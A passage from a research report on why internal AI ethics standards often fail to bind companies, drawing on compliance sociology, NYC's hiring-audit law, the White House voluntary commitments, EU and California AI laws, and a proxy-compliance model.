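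Edelman calls these offices and rules symbolic structures because they make an employer's attention to the law visible. An employer unsure exactly what the law required could still show a judge or a job applicant that somebody was in charge of obeying it. Organisations close to the public sphere, such as government agencies, tended to create these structures sooner, as one would expect if they were seeking legitimacy. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), an introduction to her work, lists three features of a law that encourage this response: ambiguity, regulation of procedures, and weak government enforcement. A company's own AI principles usually share at least the ambiguity and the weak government enforcement.

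Dobbin and Sutton, in *The Strength of a Weak State*, found a similar pattern in 279 organisations. Changes in the law on equal opportunity, workplace safety and employee benefits led employers to set up compliance departments.

An equal-opportunity office that serves as a symbol to reassure outsiders can also change how managers hire. Edelman's survey could explain why these offices spread, but it did not measure whether discrimination fell in the organisations that had them.

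She later studied what happens when a dispute reaches court. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), written with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, traces the history of grievance procedures, the internal channels through which employees complain about discrimination. Personnel specialists told employers that these procedures would protect them from lawsuits, although courts had given this idea little support. Many employers adopted them anyway, and because the procedures became so common, judges gradually came to see them as a sign of fair treatment. This made the specialists' advice partly true. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

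Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help shape the law they are supposed to obey. In 2011 she and four colleagues tested the idea on a random sample of federal discrimination rulings spanning 35 years. Judges increasingly mentioned employers' internal structures and inferred from them that the employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the structures worked. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power.

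This gives an employer a reason to have a procedure but much less reason to find out whether it works. An internal study showing that complaints lead to no action could weaken the employer's defence. An AI company would face the same incentive if courts or regulators accepted a completed impact assessment as proof of care.

Compliance structures may also do little to prevent misconduct. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, points out that American law in areas from pollution to health care reduces penalties for organisations with "effective" internal compliance structures, and argues that there is little evidence that these deter wrongdoing. However, these structures vary a great deal. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's 2016 book on the subject, treats it as an open question when symbolic structures might be effective,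 and research on diversity programmes partly answers it.

### Which diversity programmes changed who became a manager?

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), compared American employers' diversity programmes. They combined federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey that asked when each workplace had introduced each programme. This let them compare each workplace before and after it introduced a programme, while allowing for trends that affected all employers. They measured the shares of managers who were white women, Black women and Black men.

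| Approach | Examples | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | A diversity committee, full-time diversity staff, an affirmative action plan with targets | The broadest increases |
| Reduce isolation | Mentoring, networking groups | Modest effects, which differed between groups |
| Reduce managers' bias | Diversity training, performance reviews that rate managers on diversity | The weakest effects |

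After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%. The odds rose by about 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. These effects are large for a committee but small in absolute terms. If Black women held 2% of management jobs at a workplace, a 27% rise in the odds would bring their share to about 2.5%.

Training, performance reviews, mentoring and networking also had better results at workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. One likely reason is that people check their biases when they expect someone to review their decisions. A committee that includes managers from several departments can also take its ideas back to those departments and notice if nobody acts on them. By contrast, a manager who attends a course may return to a job where nobody asks about the subject again.

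The study has much better data than any study of AI ethics teams, but it isn't an experiment. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have appointed a committee and also promoted more women, even if the committee itself had no effect. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes differences that stay the same over time, but not the effect of a change of leadership in the year the committee was appointed. The survey also relied on people to remember when programmes had started, sometimes decades earlier.

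Later experiments support the finding on training. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a 2022 review by Patricia Devine and Tory Ash, which found that workplace diversity training had small effects or none. They also cite a large field experiment in which training reduced measured bias in some groups but did not necessarily reduce discrimination. Psychologists designed the courses in these studies using research on how attitudes change, so an ordinary employer's course may well do worse. This is another reason not to read much into Microsoft's course completion figure.

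Outside pressure can work much like assigned responsibility. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) compared lawsuits with government compliance reviews, in which officials examine an employer's personnel practices. Reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects on the number of women and minorities in management. Kalev and Dobbin argue that this is because a review changes an organisation's routines, while a lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more expensive. Reviews from the 1970s still had an effect in the 1990s, after the government had relaxed enforcement.

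### Two accounts of privacy officers

Privacy offices are the compliance offices most similar to AI ethics teams, and many companies gave them their first AI ethics work. Researchers disagree about how well privacy offices work.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave a favourable account of corporate privacy offices in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers described privacy as meeting customers' expectations, which went beyond what any statute required, even though American privacy law was patchy and critics expected companies to do the minimum. The officers had access to senior executives and placed privacy staff in business units, where the staff could influence products early.

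Bamberger and Mulligan think uncertainty about the law helped privacy officers gain influence. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, had not said exactly what it would punish, so executives needed an expert to judge what might cause trouble. New laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches made failures public and embarrassing. In their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they compared five countries and found similarly influential officers in Germany. In France and Spain, where companies focused more on meeting detailed legal requirements, privacy officers had less influence on the business.

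Edelman blamed ambiguous law for symbolic offices, but Bamberger and Mulligan credit it with making privacy officers more powerful. Both could be right, because an ambiguous rule lets a company choose an undemanding interpretation but also makes it rely on whoever interprets the rule. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much the company fears the regulator and the press.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed people further down the hierarchy, including engineers and others who designed technology products, and lawyers who wrote privacy notices. Privacy played little part in most of the design work. Engineers often understood it narrowly, for example as keeping data secure or telling users what the company collects, and seldom dealt with privacy staff while designing a product.

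In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with scores of technology workers, Waldman argues that the companies were partly responsible for this. They confined privacy staff to tasks such as keeping records and reviewing finished designs, and the staff came to see these tasks as protecting people. Waldman applies Edelman's theory to describe assessments and audits that substitute for protecting privacy.

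The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different people at different times. Bamberger and Mulligan chose admired privacy officers, who could explain their strategy but might not know what a junior engineer did with it. Waldman interviewed engineers, who knew their own work but could have missed decisions a privacy officer had made before they joined a project. His interviews also came later, when companies faced more privacy rules and more software vendors were selling ways to document compliance. A chief privacy officer might honestly say that her company builds privacy into its products, while an engineer a few levels below her has never met anyone from her office.

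Bamberger and Mulligan mostly asked how officers understood their role and what position they had in the company, while Waldman asked how people designed products. Neither project measured whether companies with strong privacy officers collected less personal data. Waldman's evidence is more direct on whether a central standard reaches practice, because it comes from the people who are supposed to apply the standard.

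### Factories that promise to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had offered to reduce fines for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed the cause. Short and Toffel treated joining this scheme as a promise to self-police and used regulators' records to check whether the facilities' compliance then improved.

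Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to keep it.

Surveillance helped, but explicit threats did not. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some managers want to obey the law, and regular inspections remind them what it requires and assure them that competitors must obey it too. A manager who joins to escape a specific penalty has already achieved their main aim by signing.

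The study compares facilities that chose whether to join, so those that improved may have differed from the others in ways that aren't in the records. Regulators also inspect some facilities more than others for good reasons, although Short and Toffel used statistical controls to allow for this. The result on poor compliers is the most worrying for AI because it suggests that a company that keeps breaking its own rules is unlikely to change after publishing new ones.

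### Laboratory safety staff

Laboratory scientists resemble AI engineers more than factory managers do. They have high status, know their equipment better than any inspector, and often regard rules as an interruption. For *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey observed how safety staff dealt with scientists at a research university. The university was introducing a new system for managing environmental, health and safety risks after trouble with federal regulators.

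Huising and Silbey start from the view that no organisation can remove every difference between its rules and its work. The more successful safety staff kept that difference within acceptable limits through what the researchers call relational regulation. It had four parts:

- **Narrating the gap.** Staff talked openly about where laboratory work departed from the rules.
- **Inquiring without constraint.** They asked anyone who might know the cause, whatever that person's rank or department.
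- **Integrating accounts.** They put together what scientists, technicians and administrators told them, even when these people saw the problem differently.
- **Crafting accommodations.** They agreed on a practical fix that met the purpose of the rule.

Suppose an inspector keeps finding unlabelled chemical waste in one laboratory. She could cite the laboratory each month, and its head would probably apologise each time. But if she learns that the labels are in an office that is locked when students clear up after 6 p.m., she can have a box of labels fixed to the wall. This approach is hard to write into a procedure because the next laboratory may have the same violation for a different reason.

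Meyer and Rowan described organisations in which people stay on good terms by not inspecting one another's work. The safety staff Huising and Silbey studied inspected constantly and still got on with the scientists, because they treated most violations as problems to solve rather than offences.

In a later study, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two groups of university safety specialists with similar formal authority. One group kept doing menial jobs in the laboratories, such as routine checks, and the other handed these jobs to someone else. Scientists were more willing to follow requests from the first group, because regular visits had taught those specialists how each laboratory operated and had let the scientists get to know them. An AI ethics team that only sends out templates may be giving up the same advantage.

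Both studies observed people's behaviour instead of relying on interviews. But they took place in universities, where researchers rarely have a launch date, and they did not test whether laboratories with friendlier inspectors had fewer accidents. The safety staff also had legal backing, so the studies don't show that good relationships can replace authority.

### Local adaptation or company-wide consistency?

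If the right fix differs from one laboratory to the next, head office may do harm by insisting on a single method. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility in four multinationals: two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company. From 81 interviews and 70 documents, the researchers identified 13 social or environmental initiatives that had been carried out and whose results they could judge.

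The researchers counted an initiative as successful if both managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had achieved its purpose. In three cases managers thought it had but the beneficiaries disagreed, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries. A company that surveyed only its managers would have counted all three as successes.

Two of the companies, which the researchers call SouthMining and WaterCo, let local managers find out what a community needed and adapt their methods to it. The others, NorthMining and TobaCo, gathered information at headquarters and standardised their methods. Five of the seven initiatives at SouthMining and WaterCo succeeded, compared with one of the six at NorthMining and TobaCo.

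NorthMining's worst failure involved a mine in a developing country. The company partnered with the local authorities so that the surrounding communities would benefit economically, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the tax money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The head of NorthMining's legal department said, "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes." The company had followed its policy, but nobody had found out where the money was going or changed the arrangement.

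TobaCo helped create a foundation to eliminate child labour on tobacco farms, and the foundation took similar modest steps everywhere, such as building schools. At WaterCo, by contrast, employees in each region worked out with local people where to spend money on schools and other community projects.

At the adaptable companies, 12 of the 45 people interviewed also said, without being asked, that social responsibility increased profits, while none of the 36 at the other two companies did. Managers at the consistent companies were more likely to describe social responsibility as protection against risk. Athanasopoulou and colleagues argue that managers who take the commercial benefit for granted don't have to keep proving it, so they can ask whether a project helps anyone. Ethics workers at AI companies are rarely free to set the commercial case aside in this way.

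The numbers are too small to show whether one approach works better. If the two worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The initiatives also varied in difficulty. Ending child labour on tobacco farms, for example, is much harder than paying for local schools. Athanasopoulou and colleagues add that they could not fully trace how each initiative developed, and that they had not asked directly about local knowledge because they recognised its importance only after finishing the interviews.

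Even so, the exceptions fit their explanation. Staff on the two failed projects at SouthMining and WaterCo had not learned about local conditions or adapted to them, while staff on NorthMining's one successful project had studied the local situation. This is useful evidence for Wijen's trade-off between compliance and results, which he had supported mainly with theory.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues accept that uniform safety measures can reduce pollution accidents, but suggest that a company needs local experiments to go beyond limiting the worst harm. They also warn that outsiders can assess whether a company acts consistently much more easily than whether it learns well. An auditor could therefore give NorthMining a better mark than WaterCo.

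### From ceremony to practice

A rule adopted as a show for outsiders can also come to be followed in practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) traces one such change through a long-term study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, rule-based method for allocating its budget. At first, its leaders kept using their own discretion, as they preferred, while presenting the new method as the basis for their decisions.

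To make the official procedure for allocating money convincing, the agency's leaders hired staff with professional training in the formal method. The new staff believed in the method. As more of them joined and some gained influence, they objected that the agency wasn't following its official procedure, and their objections eventually led the agency to begin following it.

The same could happen at an AI company whose executives hire sincere ethics staff for appearances. However, Tilcsik studied a single agency, and the change depended on conditions that many organisations lack. The believers became numerous, stayed for years, and worked on the budget itself. A central ethics team may have plenty of believers but no part in the decisions its standard is supposed to govern.

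American equal-opportunity specialists also outlasted the conditions that created their jobs. Employers hired them in the 1970s, when the government was actively enforcing the law, but the Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes how the specialists kept their programmes going by arguing that a diverse workforce could help a company recruit staff and reach customers. Dobbin and Sutton observed that managers across compliance departments similarly came to justify their departments in economic terms and stopped mentioning the law that had prompted them.

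A programme that survives by changing its purpose from preventing discrimination to helping the business can drop complaints it once had to deal with, even when they were expensive. Ethics workers accept the same trade-off when they offer engineers a "better product".

### What carries over to AI

The finding on assigned responsibility probably carries over to AI best, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to hiring. A fairness test assigned to "the product team" can lapse because no one person is responsible for it, as can a diversity goal assigned to everyone. But Kalev and colleagues could measure the effect of responsibility only because employers had counted their managers in the same categories every year for three decades. AI companies have no equivalent figure. They replace models within months, change their tests and add new uses, so this year's error gap may not be comparable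 with last year's.

The speed of change at AI companies also makes relational regulation harder. A safety officer may visit the same laboratory for years, but an AI company may reorganise a product team soon after an ethics specialist has worked out why it skips its tests. The approach should work better when the same people stay with a product, such as a speech-recognition service that one team improves over many years.

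For a mining company, local adaptation means adapting to a place, and a mistake at one mine usually stays there. In AI the nearest equivalent is adapting to a product, such as a lending tool or a health chatbot, and its users. Teams can adapt their fairness tests to each product, but the products often share an underlying model, and a fault in that model affects all of them. Using a uniform test for the shared model and different tests for each product would fit the evidence better than either method alone.

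Learning about catastrophic risk by trial and error would be reckless. WaterCo could run a pilot project, see that it had failed and try something else, but a developer can't release a model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. Uniform rules for preventing industrial accidents are a safer comparison, although engineers can learn from near misses in industry, and near misses are still rare for the worst dangers of AI.

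AI's one advantage over all the older fields is faster testing. A factory inspector visits a few times a year, but an engineer can rerun an automated test on every new version of a model overnight. Where a harm is easy to define, a company could learn within days whether a rule works. Kalev and colleagues needed decades of records to learn the same about diversity committees. For harms such as a gradual loss of trust in news, neither faster testing nor waiting longer will help until somebody finds a way to measure them.

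In Tilcsik's study, an organisation began to follow a ceremonial rule only after people who believed in it had spent years inside. AI ethics staff have often had much less time, as at OpenAI and Twitter. Equal-opportunity specialists survived a hostile decade partly because thousands of employers had hired them and they had a profession with shared training and journals. AI ethics workers are beginning to build a profession too, but for now a single round of layoffs can remove most of the people at a company who know why a rule exists.

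## Do laws and outside audits make internal standards bind?

A legal duty stays in force even if a company dismisses everyone who worked on it. It could also give a central ethics team some of the influence it usually lacks. A product manager risks little by skipping a fairness test that only an internal rule requires, but if a law requires the test, skipping it could get the company fined. A law could also set the score a model must reach, which would give engineers a definite target. And executives would find it harder to cut the team's budget if the company needed the team in order to comply with the law.

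But the same duty can encourage paperwork, because regulators can check documents more easily than they can check for harm, and American courts have sometimes accepted paperwork as a sign of fairness. If documents satisfy the law, a central team may get a bigger budget and spend most of it on producing them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that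 it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for another form of assessment, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb federal regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. Engineers therefore still have no legal standard for what ratio is good enough.

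Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other factor
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's judgement

Suppose a company ranks applicants by a software score (40%), their experience (35%) and their education (25%). The law covers the software at these weights, but not if the company changes them to 35%, 40% and 25%, even though the company would still use the same tool and reject mostly the same people. A company lawyer could recommend this change in good faith, and a central ethics team would then lose its legal argument for testing the tool.

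Most employers rent these tools from vendors, who hold the models and the training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company elsewhere, so the duty falls on the employers, who know less than the vendors about how the tools work.

### Why a missing notice proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. Acting as determined job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

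Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 18 audits don't show that about 95% broke it. Compliance would be 90% if only 20 of them used a covered tool, and 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. Some are innocent: the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have sent the notice by email or post, or may have put the document somewhere hard to find. Others suggest a violation: the employer may never have heard of the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen a notice sent only to applicants.

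The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This changed its practice, but it is unclear whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software.

An employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to keep it private. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results are consistent with this being common, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below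 0.8.

### What the published audits measured

A larger collection of audits gives less favourable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of the 116 contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can report dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

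The data behind the ratios was a bigger problem. The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful test, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit can't detect a biased tool, because random scores favour a group only by chance.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and that these audits seemed to share some results. Pooling gives auditors a larger sample, but employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not at another.

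Missing information was even more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 18% and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. If it advanced all 50, women would do better than men. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%. They acknowledge that the worst case is very unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves many of the results in doubt.

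The law permitted most of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This builds means-ends decoupling into the law, because an employer can comply fully and still not learn whether its tool discriminates.

Auditors also have little power over the companies that hire them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on the history of audits in other fields, where companies have compromised auditors by choosing and paying them, and auditors have struggled to get access. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of AI auditors from the same year, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found that 80% had made recommendations that clients did not implement. That figure may overstate the problem, because it would include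 an auditor whose clients accepted 49 recommendations and rejected one. But it does suggest that companies can disregard an outside auditor's advice, just as they can an internal ethics team's.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her. Applicants who did suspect it would have struggled to report it. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly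 broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. These are not proven violations, and several could belong to the same company. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not have caught the most obvious offender, an employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing.

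The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

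Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state auditors say proactive enforcement is permitted but rare. Both could be right if the department can read employers' websites without a complaint but can't demand their internal records.

Enforcement may now get tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money and staff and a research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. A central ethics team could also use that inventory.

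Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all. That would strengthen an internal team even if job seekers never read an audit. The evidence for this so far is that a few employers say they stopped using the software.

### Promises to the White House

Companies have also made public promises with no penalty for breaking them. Seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. The commitments covered testing, security, public reporting and research on harms to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end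 of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

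One question applies directly to central teams because it covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety staff. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Google's published documents described trust and safety assessments as part of its pre-launch process for models.

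These scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company with a powerful safety team would fail the question if it disclosed too little, and companies have good reasons to say little about how they protect model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, despite the chatbot rules that Reuters later exposed.

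Wang and colleagues can't say whether the promises changed anything, since they had no scores from before July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But the members are also among the largest developers, which have more staff to write reports and may have done much of this work anyway. The researchers recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, say what evidence would show a company had met it, and require a public report. A central team could use the same advice when writing internal standards.

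### Duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also run a quality-management system that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff, which could help a central team a great deal because particular people would be responsible for the work.

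None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The deadline for the listed uses had been August 2026, so a central team that was asking for testers to meet it now has to justify the same request with a deadline 16 months later.

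Even then, many companies will check themselves. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that the Act lets providers of some high-risk systems assess their own conformity. These providers also control much of the evidence, including the training data and test procedures. For general-purpose models, by contrast, the EU's AI Office can demand information and carry out its own evaluations.

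California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. Its main duties apply to developers that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks and how its internal governance makes sure staff do so. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

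The company must then follow its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is about as directly as a law can make an internal standard bind, and a safety team could quote it to an executive who wants to skip a required test. But the company writes the framework, and a lawyer might prefer "we will apply appropriate safeguards" to a stated threshold that a prosecutor could check, because a vague promise is harder to break. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue for each violation, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

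### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson use an economic model to explain why a company might satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little about harm, which they call proxy compliance. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a bank, and decides how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on making it safer. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish the vendor for harm only if someone produces evidence.

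The bank buys any system that meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a completed set of documents. The vendor therefore does only the minimum, because going further would cost money and make its mistakes easier to catch.

Its spending on safety depends on this formula:

**e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)**

Here *e* is mitigation, the amount by which the vendor reduces the probability of harm. *λF* is the penalty the vendor faces if evidence emerges, and *k* reflects how expensive mitigation is. *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own disclosures and the bank's monitoring, which are the ordinary channels. *H* also includes a small extra reward for safety, because the bank monitors less when it has less to worry about. *Δ* is the additional exposure from independent audits that the vendor doesn't control. Mitigation stops rising once it has removed all the harm.

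Switching costs work through *H*. If the bank has built its procedures around the system and leaving would be very expensive, it gains little from discovering a fault because it can't credibly threaten to switch vendors. It therefore monitors less, so less evidence emerges and the vendor spends less on safety, even though the documents look the same.

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with invented numbers. Without any mitigation, the probability of harm is 60%.

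| Situation | Mitigation | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is very costly, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

The last row combines both reforms, but the audit alone accounts for the result. The paper calculates that a *Δ* of about 0.42 would remove the harm however hard it was to switch, and the example uses a *Δ* of 1.

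This result follows closely from the assumptions, because *Δ* stands for audits that are already independent, well informed and backed by penalties, and enough of those would be expected to work. Burnat and Davidson say that a ceremonial or captured audit adds little to *Δ*. On that view, New York's audit requirement adds hardly any, since the employer picks the auditor, the vendor holds the data and the city rarely checks. Mandatory incident reports, such as California's, would add a separate term to the formula, but only if companies report fully and the state acts on the reports.

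The model also treats the vendor as a single decision-maker that cares about sales, costs and penalties. It leaves out rival vendors, long-term reputation, and ethics staff who want a safer product for its own sake. A vendor might do more than the formula predicts if its central team is influential, or less if its product managers ignore the legal department. The paper presents its numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

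Researchers could test the model's predictions that giving outsiders better access will lead vendors to spend more on mitigation and narrow the gap between the performance they report and what others measure. New York may soon provide some evidence, because the city has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations where appropriate. If the model is right, employers and vendors who expect these checks should start changing their tools. If they only post more audits, either the checks were too weak or the model leaves out something important.

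## Which structural changes could make standards count?

A legal duty only works through the people inside a company, and the company decides who can stop a launch, who pays for a test and whose promotion depends on the result. Changing these arrangements could make a standard more effective, but each change addresses a different reason a written rule might fail to reduce harm.

| Remedy | The break it could repair | Closest evidence |
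|---|---|---|
| Tests that run by default | Teams skip the test | Interviews at AI companies |
| Ethics questions in existing privacy or security reviews | Teams ignore a separate ethics form | Interviews at AI companies |
| Launch gates and stop authority | Teams skip the test or ignore its result | Interviews and a few company cases |
| A right of appeal | A product manager rejects a sound finding | A few remarks in interviews |
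| Reserved money and engineering time | Teams cannot afford to test or repair | Interviews, and advice from privacy work |
| Ethics results in goals and promotions | Teams gain nothing by acting on a finding | A security experiment with students |
| Independent reporting lines and internal audit | Nobody with power learns that a rule has lapsed | Studies of audit in other industries |
| Protection for staff who report problems | People stay silent | Interviews about fear, but no test of the remedy |

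None of these changes directly fixes the last problem, where a team follows the rule and changes the product but the harm continues. Fixing that requires better tests and someone to check what happens after release.

### Making a test hard to skip

Product teams are less likely to skip a test if their usual software runs it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) looks at organisations where local teams make many of their own decisions. Central teams there often supplied toolkits and templates without requiring anyone to use them. People were more likely to use the ones built into platforms where they already developed or monitored models. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, a central service supplied measurements to every product team, so teams didn't have to write their own tests.

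Automatic tests can produce more results than anyone can read. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a global company may have hundreds of groups of users to compare. An average across all of them can hide a serious problem in one. If a feature fails 5% of the time for 199 groups and 30% of the time for one, the average failure rate is still only about 5.1%. The engineer's team therefore considered reporting how much the groups varied and which were outliers. Testing each group separately would raise too many false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 200 tests would produce about ten even if the product treated everyone equally. If that happens every week, engineers will learn to dismiss the alarms, including real ones.

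A default test also repairs only the first break, because engineers can still launch with a poor score unless the software blocks them until someone fixes the problem or signs an exception.

Another way to reach busy teams is to add ethics questions to a review they already have to pass. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had worked on fairness. One was a data scientist whose company had repeatedly rejected a separate fairness checklist but required every product team to answer ten privacy questions before a launch. The data scientist made allies in the privacy team and added some fairness questions to its form. Nobody had to persuade teams to fill it in, and people elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness.

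Joining an existing privacy review is a good way to get started, but the evidence for it is one practitioner's own account, which doesn't include any change to a product. Everyone in the study who used this tactic worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, where privacy procedures were probably well established. A smaller company may have no such review to join. At the start-up in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the person in charge of AI governance instead held a workshop during a two-day strategy meeting that had already brought remote developers to headquarters.

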